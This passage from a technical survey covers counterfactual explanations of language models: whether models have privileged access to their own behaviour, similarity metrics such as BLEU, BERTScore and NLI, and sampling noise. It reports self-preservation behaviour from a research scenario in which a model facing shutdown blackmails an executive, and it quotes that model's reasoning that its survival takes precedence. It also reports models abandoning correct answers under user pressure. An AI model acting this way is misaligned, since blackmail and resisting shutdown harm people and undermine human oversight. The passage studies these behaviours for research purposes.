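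Training was essential. Untrained Qwen got everything right in only 9 percent of cases and predicted a change only 9 percent of the time, although its answer changed on two thirds of the test questions. The models in most studies of self-generated counterfactuals had no such training, so we can infer little about them from the advantage that Li and colleagues found.

The advantage seems to come mainly from the model knowing its own answer to the question, and less from it knowing how much the hint matters. This is visible because the two models received different hints. Qwen's hint stated the answer, while Llama's named the answer to a "previous, unrelated question". Because the hints were random, about a quarter should have matched the answer the model would have given anyway. The number of changed answers implies that Qwen changed its answer in about 89 percent of the cases where the hint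 contradicted it, and Llama in about half.

An explainer that has Qwen's answer without the hint can therefore usually tell whether the hint changed it by checking whether that answer matches the hint. Qwen can get that answer by solving the question as usual. When Llama is the explained model, the explainer must also predict when a hint will be persuasive. Llama's lead over Qwen in predicting a change is then only 3 points, compared with Qwen's 16-point lead when Qwen is the explained model.

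### Similarity instead of self-knowledge

A model may predict its own answers well because the same beliefs produce both the prediction and the answer. Suppose a model believes that most drugs are unsafe for people with a chronic illness. When asked for an edit that would reverse its answer about the children's drug, it adds "with asthma", and it then answers "not safe" to the edited question. The model doesn't need to examine itself to do this, and an outside model with the same belief would write the same edit.

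*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that if two models learned from different data, each may predict itself better than the other does because of their differences, without any introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues similarly about models that describe their own internal activity. A model already works with its own internal representations, while an outside model must first learn to translate them, so its advantage follows from the architecture.

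Some of Li and colleagues' own results support this. They also trained models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity, and a judge rated how well the descriptions matched reference labels. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 on its own features, while its predecessor Llama-3-8B and a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions both scored 77. Qwen3-8B scored 70. When the explained model was Gemma-2-9B, its instruction-following version scored 57 and Gemma-2-9B itself scored 43.

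Li and colleagues found that explainers did better the more their internal activity resembled that of the explained model. The siblings did no worse than the model itself, which suggests that being the same model isn't what counts. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 64, which rose to 74 when they first trained a component to translate the smaller model's activity into the larger model's format. They still call the pattern privileged access, which is consistent with their definition because it doesn't specify a cause.

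For someone choosing a generator, it matters little whether good edits come from introspection or similarity, except that if similarity is enough, a sibling of the explained model should write equally good edits. An outside model can also learn from running the explained model, which these experiments don't let it do. *Can LLMs Introspect?* notes that the models in one study had privileged access only compared with an observer limited to a single context, not with one who could sample the model's choices. CELL and CHIVE can both sample the explained model's choices.

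### Swapping explanations between model families

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests models without any special training. Each of 18 models classified cases such as patients or employees and explained its answers in prose. Five other models then predicted how it would classify a similar case that differed in at most two features, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

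$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain, and Acc is the predictors' accuracy. An explanation that raises accuracy from 70 to 80 percent provides a third of the possible improvement.

To test for privileged access, the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. They used the three best models from each family and chose predictors only from outside both families.

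| Family of the explained model | NSG, own explanation | NSG, another family's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations are better in every family, and none of the confidence intervals includes zero. But explanations from another family give 88 to 95 percent of the same benefit. A 3-point difference in NSG means roughly one more correct prediction in a hundred, because the predictors were already right about 70 percent of the time without any explanation.

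The outside explainers also had a harder task than a real investigator would. They had explained their own answers, and the researchers reused those explanations for a model that gave the same answers. An investigator who had seen how the explained model classified 50 patients might well write a better explanation than either that model or the outside explainers. The comparison does show that the explanations contain information specific to each model, such as how much weight it gives to a patient's age. But a model's general views on heart disease could produce both its diagnosis and its explanation, so similarity alone could explain this result too.

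Some of the advantage may come from the explained model's private reasoning, which the outside explainer did not see. The Gemma 3 models, which do not reason before they answer, have the smallest advantage, but it is still above zero, so private reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

### Outsiders that do just as well

Karvonen and colleagues ran the comparison on the results of CHIVE's prompt edits, using the same two models as Li and colleagues. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each trained on 23,944 claims about how edits change Qwen's behaviour, and separately on the same number about Llama's. The researchers then tested both models on about 1,400 to 1,500 new claims per explained model. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it.

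This experiment is the closest of these to choosing a generator. The edits change real prompts in many different ways, and the task is to predict whether a behaviour will become more or less frequent. A model with useful knowledge of what drives its own behaviour should have had an advantage.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked more broadly whether models can accurately estimate how often they behave in certain ways. They measured 12 models on nine sets of tests, covering behaviour such as lying under pressure and discrimination. In one test, a model answers an exam question correctly and the user objects. The researchers recorded how often the model abandoned the correct answer in each exam subject, then asked it to estimate these rates. Llama 3.3 70B estimated 0 percent for every subject.

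Across all the tests, the models' estimates of their own behaviour from a description of the situation had a correlation of only 0.04 with their actual behaviour. The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions. But the same models' answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted each model's behaviour about as well, with a correlation of 0.28. The models' estimates about themselves also fitted other models' behaviour (0.25) almost as well as their own (0.27).

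The average of the other models' estimates about themselves did even better, at 0.35. That comparison is less fair, because averaging removes much of the noise in individual estimates. The question about AI agents in general is the better control, because the same model answers it with the same information and only the subject changes.

Models behave nearly alike on some tests, such as the one that measures which exam subjects are difficult, so there is little specific to each model to know. In the tests where models act as customer-service agents, however, most of the measurable variation was specific to the model, and the estimates still missed nearly all of it. After subtracting what the other models' behaviour would predict, Blandfort and Pawar found a small remaining correlation of 0.12 for models that saw the exact questions. This could reflect self-knowledge or just a good reading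 of the questions.

The one clear effect of asking models about themselves was that their estimates of harmful behaviour were 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. If the same bias affects the choice of edits, an explained model may fail to suggest the edits that would make it misbehave.

### Replacement text inside a model's reasoning

Another kind of comparison involves changes to the model's own reasoning. Many recent models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and researchers can stop a model partway, change a sentence and let it continue. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) compared four sources for the new sentence. It builds on *Thought Anchors* (2025), a paper by some of the same researchers about which steps in a chain of thought matter.

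In their main scenario, a model works as an email assistant at a company. It learns from the emails that an executive is about to wipe it and is also having an affair, and it often decides to blackmail him. In a second scenario, the model may expose private information to others, which the researchers call whistleblowing. To discourage both, they inserted sentences that express doubt or ethical concern, such as "But is that ethical?" The sentences came from one of these sources:

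- The researchers wrote them by hand.
- They copied them from another model's chain of thought.
- They copied them from the same model's chain of thought in a different run.
- They let the model continue from that exact point many times and kept the sentences with the intended meaning.

Sentences from the first three sources changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing very little. The resampled sentences had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated the behaviour. The table shows how often the model continued as if the new sentence weren't there, and how often it changed its plan in the text immediately after it.

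| Source of the sentence | Ignored, blackmail | Plan changed, blackmail | Ignored, whistleblowing | Plan changed, whistleblowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, different run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

In one case the model had just noted that only the executive could start the wipe. The researchers inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this," and the model went on to discuss his keycard.

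Sentences evidently don't have more effect just because the explained model wrote them. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored its own sentences from other runs slightly more often than handwritten ones. The resampled sentences differ from both because the model wrote them in response to the text that precedes them. A person who wrote the same sentence at the same point would get the same effect, since a language model's next words depend only on the text so far and on chance.

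### Is the larger effect the true one?

Macar and colleagues conclude that artificial insertions can understate or distort the influence of a thought, which is plausible when the model ignores a quarter of them. But the table suggests that ignored sentences are only part of the reason. In the blackmail scenario, resampled sentences changed the immediate plan only 3 to 5 points more often than the others, which is too little to explain the large difference in final decisions.

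The resampling procedure itself may contribute. Macar and colleagues first inserted sentences at the five positions where resampling had already had the largest effect on the outcome, which favours resampling. They found a similar pattern when they repeated the test at random positions, so the choice of positions is not the main reason.

They selected resampled sentences that were close in meaning to the intended thought, measured by embedding similarity, but a sentence chosen this way can still contain other content. A resampled expression of doubt may also mention a new option or a fact from the emails, and that addition, not the doubt, could cause the change in the decision. The same problem occurs when a generator should change only the comment about the waiter but also removes the praise for the decor.

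A resampled sentence also replaces one from a chain of thought that ended in blackmail, so part of the drop could come from removing the original sentence rather than from the doubt in the new one. Testing resampled sentences that express no doubt, at the same positions, would show how large this part is.

The procedure matters even more for a second measure in the same paper. When researchers remove a sentence from a chain of thought, the model often writes the same idea again soon after, which hides the effect of the removal. Macar and colleagues therefore took only the continuations in which the idea never reappeared and measured how far their distribution of outcomes differed from the original. On this measure, sentences that make a plan have the largest effects, while sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", have almost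 none.

This selection can create an effect by itself. If a continuation never mentions a plan to threaten the executive, it will rarely end in a threat, whatever role the removed sentence played. This may partly explain the large effect of planning sentences. The result for self-preservation is more convincing, because its effect stayed near zero even though the selection would tend to inflate it.

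None of this is a strong argument for letting the explained model edit prompts. Resampling works well inside a chain of thought because the model normally writes that text. Users write the prompts, so a prompt edit is natural if a user might have written it, and the explained model is not obviously better than another language model at imitating users. The lesson is that an edit should fit its context, which was also the reason for filling gaps with T5 instead of inserting random words.

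### Why the results differ

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but not universal or reliable. The kind of task probably explains much of the disagreement. Models had a clear advantage when predicting a single short answer, such as an exam option, but little or none when predicting how often something happens over many responses or whether a challenge would change their answer.

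Blandfort and Pawar offer a reason for this. A short answer already forms inside the model while it reads the prompt, so training can teach the model to report it. But the model's processing of any single prompt does not contain the rate at which it gives in to users over hundreds of conversations. CHIVE's claims are also about rates, although each concerns only one prompt and an edited version of it.

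The amount of training data may also matter, but the evidence is mixed. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that on varied tasks a model must first learn its own general habits from the examples, as an outsider would, and that any private information becomes useful only after that. If so, the model's advantage over an outsider should appear with more data. Li and colleagues found the reverse when models described internal features. With less than 1 percent of the training data, Llama already reached 71 to 89 percent of its final scores on its own features, while Qwen lagged far behind, so Llama's advantage was largest when data was scarce. Training both models on increasing numbers of CHIVE's claims would show which pattern applies to prompt edits.

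Training a model to explain itself can also change the behaviour it has to explain. Blandfort and Pawar found that a model trained on records of its own behaviour partly describes how it behaved before training. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports the opposite, that trained models describe their new behaviour better than the old behaviour in their training examples. When Karvonen and colleagues kept Qwen's ordinary behaviour almost fixed during training, its predictions did not improve, so changes in behaviour probably did not hide an advantage in their experiment.

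A capable outside model can make up for its lack of private information. Opus 4.8 was given only the conversation and the claim, and it predicted the effects of CHIVE's edits about as well as the models trained on thousands of examples. Knowledge of how language models usually respond to prompts seems to be enough for most of these predictions, and a more capable model has more of it.

The advantage of having the explained model write its own counterfactuals probably depends on how different the outside model is from it. Llama and GPT-4o come from different companies, as do Llama and Qwen, but the two models in *Truth or Twist?* belong to the same family and gained almost nothing from writing their own edits.

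## Measuring how far an answer has changed

Whichever model writes the edits, a search has to score each new answer before it can rank the candidates or decide to stop. Many of the formulas for doing this measure how similar two texts are, and counterfactual methods use them for two purposes. Researchers compare the original prompt with the edited one to check that the edit is small, and they compare the two answers, where they take a low similarity score to mean that the response has changed. Counting shared words works better for comparing prompts than for comparing answers, because the size of an edit depends on wording, while a change in the response is usually a change in meaning.

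### Similarity between prompts

The most common measure of an edit is the number of inserted, deleted or replaced words, known as the Levenshtein distance. Luss and colleagues divide it by the length of the original prompt, which gives 1/6, or 0.17, for adding "please" to "Is the drug safe for children" and 2/6, or 0.33, for adding "with asthma". Kalyvas and colleagues turn the distance into a similarity, which they call closeness:

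$$\text{closeness}(x, x') = 1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}(x, x')}{\max(|x|, |x'|)}$$

where $|x|$ is the length of the text. Jaccard similarity compares the sets of words in the two texts, $A$ and $B$:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The polite prompt and the original share six of the seven words that occur in either, so their Jaccard similarity is 6/7, or 0.86. For the asthma prompt it is 6/8, or 0.75. Closeness measured in words gives the same two values here. The two measures differ when words change places. "The tenant owes the landlord" and "the landlord owes the tenant" contain the same words, so their Jaccard similarity is 1, but their Levenshtein distance is two word replacements.

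*SAGE* (Goel, Lee and Ramchandran, 2025) tested how well such measures track the amount of changed text. It inserted meaningless filler into documents or removed part of them, and compared each measure with the curve $1/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the inserted or removed share. Jaccard similarity scored 0.905 out of 1, and the best embedding models scored 0.794. But Jaccard had a built-in advantage in the insertion tests, because it equals exactly $1/(1+p)$ when the filler adds $p$ times as many new words as the document already has. In the removal tests, where its formula doesn't match the curve, Jaccard did no better than edit distance. Either is good enough for measuring the size of an edit.

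An embedding model turns a text into a vector, and researchers compare two vectors $u$ and $v$ by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Kalyvas and colleagues report this cosine for the original and edited prompts as a sign that the edits preserve meaning. *Why Are You Wrong?* (Preintner, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) shows why that sign is doubtful. The paper explains a model that reads a description and picks one of two 3D objects. When the model picks the wrong object, a search replaces words in the description until the model picks the right one, favouring replacements that keep the cosine high.

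The final descriptions had an average cosine of 0.74 to 0.86 with the originals, depending on the model and the method. Yet GPT-4o-mini judged between 50 and 85 percent of the pairs dissimilar or very dissimilar. One method often replaced "thick" with "thin". This small edit changed the model's choice, so it is a valid counterfactual, but the new description may no longer be true of the object, and the cosine does not detect this. Preintner and colleagues acknowledge that the cosine penalises unrelated words too little as long as the key parts of the description remain.

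### CELL's three scores for answers

Here $x_0$ and $y_0$ are the original prompt and answer, and $x_c$ and $y_c$ are the edited prompt and the new answer. Luss and colleagues define three scoring functions, and a higher score on any of them means a better counterfactual.

The preference score comes from a model trained to predict which of two answers people would find more helpful. It reads the original question with both answers and gives each a probability:

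$$g_{\text{pref}} = P(y_0 \text{ is more helpful}) - P(y_c \text{ is more helpful})$$

Someone who is interested in better replies as well as worse ones could use the absolute value of this score.

The contradiction score uses an NLI model:

$$g_{\text{contr}} = P(y_c \text{ contradicts } y_0) - P(y_0 \text{ contradicts } y_0)$$

The second term should be close to zero, but an NLI model can detect a contradiction between a text and itself. Subtracting the term removes some of that error.

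The third score, BLEU_SUMM, combines the two uses of similarity in one formula:

$$g_{\text{BLEU}} = 0.2 \cdot \text{BLEU}(x_0, x_c) + 0.8 \cdot \big(1 - \text{BLEU}(y_0, y_c)\big)$$

BLEU is a measure of word overlap from machine translation. In its standard form it is

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $p_n$ is the share of the new text's sequences of $n$ words that also occur in the original, and BP is a penalty for texts shorter than the original. The first term of BLEU_SUMM rewards a small edit to the prompt, and the second rewards an answer with different wording.

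Luss and colleagues used BLEU_SUMM for the news summaries, but there they report only how many calls the search needed. We therefore can't judge from their results whether the explanations found with BLEU_SUMM were good.

The drug example shows what can go wrong, most simply with Jaccard similarity in BLEU's place. The answer after the asthma edit, "The drug is not safe for children", has a similarity of 6/7 to the original, "The drug is safe for children". The answer after the polite edit, "Kids can take this medicine without risk", has a similarity of 0. The combined scores are

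$$\text{please:} \quad 0.2 \cdot \tfrac{6}{7} + 0.8 \cdot (1 - 0) \approx 0.97$$

$$\text{with asthma:} \quad 0.2 \cdot \tfrac{6}{8} + 0.8 \cdot \big(1 - \tfrac{6}{7}\big) \approx 0.26$$

The search therefore returns "please". Different weights would not help, because the polite edit is ahead on both terms.

Using BLEU itself leads to the same choice for a slightly different reason. The word "not" is in the middle of the new answer, so every four-word sequence in that answer contains it. None of these sequences occurs in the original, so $p_4$ is zero and so is the whole product. The reversed answer and the paraphrase therefore both have a BLEU score of zero, and the choice depends on the similarity of the prompts.

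| Edit | Prompt similarity (BLEU) | Answer similarity (BLEU) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| please | 0.81 | 0 | 0.96 |
| with asthma | 0.68 | 0 | 0.94 |

Many implementations of BLEU replace zero counts with small positive numbers. Doing so would raise the reversed answer's similarity score and put "please" further ahead.

The contradiction score should be higher for the asthma edit, because "not safe" contradicts "safe" and the paraphrase doesn't. The preference score is harder to predict, because both new answers reply to the question and a model that rates helpfulness can't determine which is true of an invented drug.

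### How the scores respond to a reversal

The same thing happens with real texts. *LexFlip* (2026) measures how far a similarity score moves when an edit reverses the meaning of a legal sentence, as a fraction of the range between the scores for an identical sentence and an unrelated one. In *LexFlip*, one version of BERTScore, a popular similarity measure, gives 1.000 to an identical sentence, 0.193 to an unrelated statute and 0.982 to a sentence with the opposite meaning. The reversal therefore moves the score by 0.018 out of a range of 0.807, or about 2 percent.

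| Score | Share of the range used by a reversal |
|---|---|
| Seven embedding and BERTScore variants | 2 to 4% |
| Jaccard similarity | 8% |
| NLI in both directions | 67% |

The way BERTScore works explains why it barely moves. It computes a vector for every word in its context, pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text, and averages the similarities:

$$\text{BERTScore}(s, \hat s) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j \, \cos(h_i, \hat h_j)$$

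Here $h_1, \dots, h_m$ are the vectors for the words of the first text and $\hat h_j$ are those for the second. If the second text adds only "not", every word of the first still appears in it. The score changes only because the new context shifts the vectors a little.

NLI did far better, but it gave a sentence paired with itself an average entailment probability of only 0.78, although every sentence entails itself. *LexFlip* points out that NLI would have failed a common check on whether similarity scores identify identical texts, while BERTScore would have passed. An imperfect score for identical texts is tolerable if one measures it and allows for it, as the second term of CELL's contradiction score does.

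Embeddings have the same weakness as BERTScore. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) starts with the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". People rated its similarity to "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" at 0.96. Eight of nine embedding models nevertheless scored the first headline as more similar to its negation than to the second headline, and the ninth scored the two equally.

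That example is worse than average. Over many pairs of close paraphrases, eight recent models rated the paraphrase as closer to the original than the negation was 77 percent of the time. When the paraphrase was looser, with a human rating between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was closer in 52 percent of cases. Such a scorer would often rank the polite edit above the asthma edit. Giving more weight to the dimensions that respond to negation raised the 77 percent figure to 82 percent, so the embeddings contain some information about negation that the standard cosine misses.

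In radiology reports, a harmless rewrite can lower similarity scores at least as much as these errors do. According to *Beyond Fluency* (2026), paraphrasing a report on a spine scan lowered its BERTScore by 6.6 percent and its BLEU score by 14.2 percent. Reversing a finding with a negation lowered similarity by 6.6 percent, and naming the wrong location lowered it by 5.3 percent. A search for the lowest similarity would therefore be unlikely to favour reports with the wrong diagnosis over harmless paraphrases.

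BLEU is more sensitive to an inserted word than the other measures, because one insertion breaks up several word sequences. In *Assessing the Sensitivity and Alignment of FOL Closeness Metrics* (2025), which compares logical formulas instead of prose, a changed negation brought BLEU down to 0.68 but left BERTScore at 0.96. This sensitivity doesn't help much with answers in prose, because a paraphrase breaks up even more sequences.

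Paraphrases can differ greatly in wording. *perturber* (2026), a tool that rewrites questions to test whether models respond consistently, uses a language model to judge its rewrites. Some kinds of model-written rewrite had a median normalised edit distance of 0.52, yet the judge still classified them as the same question. A search for different wording can therefore find many texts whose meaning hasn't changed.

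Jaccard similarity also depends on the length of the answer. If an answer has $n$ different words and the new one only adds "not", their similarity is $n/(n+1)$, which is 0.86 for six words and 0.99 for a hundred. The same reversal looks smaller in a longer answer, so no single threshold can separate reversals from trivial changes in answers of different lengths.

### Changed numbers

Many answers depend on a number, such as a dose, a price or a date. Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *FinNuE* that BERTScore gives 0.97 to a pair of sentences that differ only in whether a company's revenue rose by 2 or by 20 percent. It also rated "4%" closer to "40%" than to "3.56%". They suggest this happens because the model behind BERTScore splits a number like 3.56 into several pieces and treats them as separate symbols, and because it readily pairs 4 with 40, which looks similar.

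They then changed the numbers in thousands of sentences from financial texts and social media. One test measured how often BERTScore ranked the variant with the closest number above the one with the most distant number. It did so 92 percent of the time for random changes and 83 percent for specific ones, such as adding a decimal or shifting a date. Another test measured how often it correctly identified which of two different sentences had changed less. It was right 67 percent of the time for random changes and 48 percent for specific ones, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

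Both tests matter for a counterfactual search. Ranking several new answers against one original resembles the first test, in which BERTScore did fairly well. Using one threshold for all prompts resembles the second, because it treats a score of, say, 0.95 as the same amount of change whatever the sentence. The 48 percent probably exaggerates the problem, though. Huang and colleagues measure a change by the plain difference between the numbers, so going from 1,000 to 1,010 counts as a bigger change than going from 2 to 9, a ranking many people would disagree with.

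### Agreement with human judgement

Few studies have asked people directly whether a prompt edit changed the meaning of a model's answer. The closest evidence comes from question answering, where annotators decide whether a model's answer matches a reference answer. *Revisiting NLI* (Balamurali and Cheng, 2025) collected 3,000 such judgements on answers from several language models and compared them with automatic scores.

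| Method | Agreement with the annotators |
|---|---|
| Shared words (F1) | 28.5% |
| Longest common word sequence (ROUGE-L) | 28.6% |
| BERTScore | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 56.2% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 83.6% |
| NLI | 83.6% |
| NLI plus a check for the reference text | 84.5% |

Word overlap fails because models answer at length. For example, when asked whether two film directors had the same nationality, Mistral 7B answered that both were American and shared a nationality. This is correct, but the reference answer is "yes", a word Mistral's answer doesn't contain, so the overlap is zero. Judging by the figures, word overlap rejected nearly every answer, although a little over 70 percent were correct. A method that accepted every answer would therefore have beaten BERTScore and the small Llama. A lower cut-off would have improved word overlap's results, but no cut-off would let it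 recognise a correct answer that shares no words with the reference.

NLI did as well as GPT-4o with a small fraction of the compute. Balamurali and Cheng note that it still misses partly correct answers and answers with several steps. This limits its use in a counterfactual search, because an edit often changes only one recommendation in a long answer.

Overlap scores can mistake a paraphrase for a change in meaning. BERTScore more often errs in the other direction. In *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a study of simplified legal sentences, it rated the preservation of meaning higher than people did in 82 percent of cases, so as a scorer it would overlook real changes. *Estimating LLM Consistency* (2025) is closer to this task because it compares several responses from a language model with each other. None of the automatic measures in that study matched users' ratings.

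High agreement with human ratings can also be misleading if people were judging something else. The embedding models that Cao tested have an average correlation of 0.87 with human ratings of similarity, but the rating scale mostly reflects the topic. Two texts on different topics get 0, and texts that are not equivalent but share some details get 0.4. A sentence and its negation therefore count as fairly similar, and a model can do very well without handling negation. In *SAGE*, the best embedding model beat the best word-based measure by 0.68 to 0.59 on agreement with human judgements, but those judgements concern the quality of summaries, so they are also of little use for testing whether a measure detects reversals.

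### The probability of the original answer

All the scores so far compare two finished texts. If the explained model gives access to its probabilities, one can instead ask how likely it would be to produce the original answer, word for word, from the edited prompt. Monteiro Paes and colleagues include this among the scorers in MExGen, their method of ranking the parts of an input. They call any function that maps an output text to a number a scalarizer, and this one is Log Prob:

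$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell} \sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p\big(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x\big)$$

Here $y_1, \dots, y_\ell$ are the tokens of the original answer, $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before position $t$, and $x$ is the edited prompt. If the answer is a single label, this is the log-probability that explanations of classifiers use. Computing it requires the model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary, because an edit can make a token of the original answer too unlikely to appear in a list of the top candidates.

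Log Prob can register a shift that is too small to alter the text of the answer. But it measures only how probable the original wording remains, so it can give a reversal and a paraphrase the same score. Suppose each of the six words in "The drug is safe for children" has a probability of 0.9 under the original prompt, for an average log-probability of −0.11. After the asthma edit, the model is likely to write "not" after "The drug is", so the probability of "safe" drops to 0.05. After the polite edit, it is likely to begin with "Kids", so the probability of "The" drops to 0.05. In both cases the other five words stay at 0.9, given the words before them, and the average is −0.59. To tell the edits apart, one would have to start the answer with "The drug is" and compare the probabilities of "safe" and "not".

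A related measure had this problem in practice. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) measures how much editing a chain of thought alters the probabilities of its tokens. The measure was especially high for paraphrases that kept the meaning, probably because they replace words in every step. Log Prob may have the same problem, but this result doesn't establish that, because it concerns rewritten reasoning rather than a fixed answer.

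MExGen's other scalarizers need only the text of the new answer:

- *Sim* is the cosine between embeddings of the two answers.
- *BERT* is BERTScore.
- *BART* and *SUMM* feed the new answer to a separate summarisation model and measure how likely that model is to produce the original answer from it.
- *Log NLI* is the log-odds that the original answer entails the new one. One can also combine both directions by taking the geometric mean of the two probabilities.

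Log NLI tests entailment in both directions, which catches changes that a one-way test would miss. For example, "The drug is safe for children" entails "The drug is safe for some children", so testing only that direction shows no change, even though the new answer is a much weaker claim. The reverse entailment fails, which shows the difference.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the rankings that the different scalarizers produced. Sim and BERT agreed closely. So did BART and SUMM, as expected, since both used the same summarisation model. The rank correlation between BERT and SUMM was 0.75 for news summaries and 0.83 for questions about a passage. Log Prob clearly differed from the rest. The average cosine between its importance scores and SUMM's was 0.61 for summaries and 0.78 for questions. This difference matters because SHAP, a widely used explanation library, uses a method like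 SUMM when a model's probabilities aren't available.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend Log Prob where it is available, because its rankings did well whichever of three scorers evaluated them. BERT's rankings came closest to Log Prob's for summaries. However, in a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, between 55 and 60 percent thought BERT explained the summary better, while about 35 percent chose Log Prob. Monteiro Paes and colleagues infer that working from text alone may sometimes lose nothing. The survey can't establish this, since participants judged how convincing the highlighted passages looked and couldn't see what the model had relied on.

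These results are also weak evidence about reversals, because removing a passage from a news article usually removes something from the summary and only rarely makes the summary claim the opposite. When answers change mainly by losing content, overlap, embedding similarity and probabilities fall together, but they diverge in cases like the asthma edit.

### When counting words is enough

Lexical similarity works when the format allows only one way to express each answer. If the explained model must reply with a sentiment label, an exam option or a number, two answers differ in meaning exactly when they differ in text. Exact comparison is then better than any embedding because it takes little compute and treats 2 and 20 as different.

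Natural language inference (NLI) also works for answers copied from a passage, such as a name or a date. Balamurali and Cheng's best method combines NLI with a simple check for whether the reference text occurs anywhere in the answer. Adding the check gained only about one percentage point, but it catches correct facts buried in long replies. It shouldn't be used alone, since it would accept "The capital is not Paris" as a match for "Paris".

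Specialised vocabulary can make overlap informative even in long texts. *BenGER* (2026) had people grade solutions to German legal problems without knowing who wrote them. BLEU scores correlated with the grades at 0.70, and sentence-embedding similarity at only 0.32. A good solution has to use particular legal terms, and paraphrasing them may be a mistake. The comparison covers just 45 solutions, and the graders used the same reference solutions as BLEU, which makes some agreement likely. Length also accounts for part of the correlation. The result is still a useful counterexample to the idea that embeddings are always better.

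Finally, overlap is the right measure if the question is about wording, such as why the model wrote "children" and not "kids".

For other open-ended answers, a scorer can measure the property the user cares about. For conversations, Luss and colleagues use a language model to rate qualities such as helpfulness or harm several times, and average the ratings. In one of their examples, a chatbot treats a situation as an emergency, and changing an earlier statement that a roommate was harming themself makes its reply less urgent. CHIVE's yes-or-no questions are similar. For the drug, the question could be "Does the answer call the drug safe?" The asthma edit changes the result from yes to no, while the polite edit leaves it at yes.

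A request to rate "similarity" is still ambiguous when a capable language model does the scoring, because it can mean a shared topic or an equivalent meaning. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) found that language models differ widely in how they score a sentence against its negation. When the instructions rewarded equivalence instead of a shared topic, Gemma's scores fell most for negated sentences.

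## Sampling noise, repeated search and errors in the scorer

Even a good scorer can mislead if the explained model gives different answers to the same prompt. Suppose the model calls the drug safe for children in 70 percent of runs and unsafe in the other 30 percent. Someone asks once and gets "safe", then adds "please" and gets "unsafe". Even if adding "please" has no effect, the second answer will be "unsafe" 30 percent of the time. If a search tries ten edits that have no effect, running each once, it has a 97 percent chance of finding at least one false reason for the first answer.

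Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely next word, removes most of this variation. But then an edit that lowers the probability of "safe" from 51 to 49 percent looks the same as one that lowers it from 99 to 1. Running each prompt many times and estimating how much the edit changes the probability is more informative.

### Prompt-counterfactual explanations

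Goethals and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-2, an early language model, and the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog". Over 100 runs, the sentiment of the stories varied widely but was negative on average. Without the word "horrible", the average rose above zero, although many stories were still negative. "Horrible" therefore explains the negative average. Someone who wanted almost no negative stories would need a different threshold, and might get a different explanation or none.

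Their algorithm looks for such explanations in four steps.

1. It generates 10 or 100 outputs from the original prompt, classifies each one and combines the results into a score, such as the share of toxic outputs. It continues only if the score is above a threshold.
2. It masks each word in turn with underscores, then samples and scores again.
3. Any word whose masking brings the score below the threshold is an explanation by itself.
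4. It then tries sets of the remaining words, starting with the smallest. When a set passes, it discards all larger sets that contain it.

The search stops after five explanations or 60 seconds. Each explanation is meant to be irreducible, which means no part of it would be enough alone. One prompt can have several irreducible explanations of different lengths, so not all of them are the shortest possible.

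The three case studies used Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B, a smaller open model.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Scorer | Outputs per prompt | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning articles | News headlines | PoliticalBiasBERT, a classifier of news articles | 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Toxic text | Openings of sentences | A toxicity classifier | 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Negative stories | Long story prompts, masked by sentence | A standard sentiment analyser | 10 | Average of 0 |

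In the first study, OLMo and Llama each wrote right-leaning articles in 8 of 10 runs for a headline in which RFK Jr. challenges Trump to a debate. Masking "Trump" reduced this to 0 runs for OLMo. For Llama, masking "Trump" was not enough, but masking "RFK" reduced it to 3.

Goethals and colleagues then picked the 20 words that appeared in OLMo's explanations most often relative to their frequency in the headlines. Among headlines they had not yet analysed, the 100 with the most of these words led to right-leaning articles 49.8 percent of the time, compared with 38.3 percent for random headlines. When they replaced the words with synonyms, such as "legal case" for "lawsuit", the rate fell to 31.4 percent. A lucky sample in the original search can't produce a difference on new headlines, so the explanations contain some real information. However, the words include names such as "Netanyahu",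 so the first comparison is partly a comparison of different topics. The synonym test lacks a control that replaces other words in the same headlines with synonyms.

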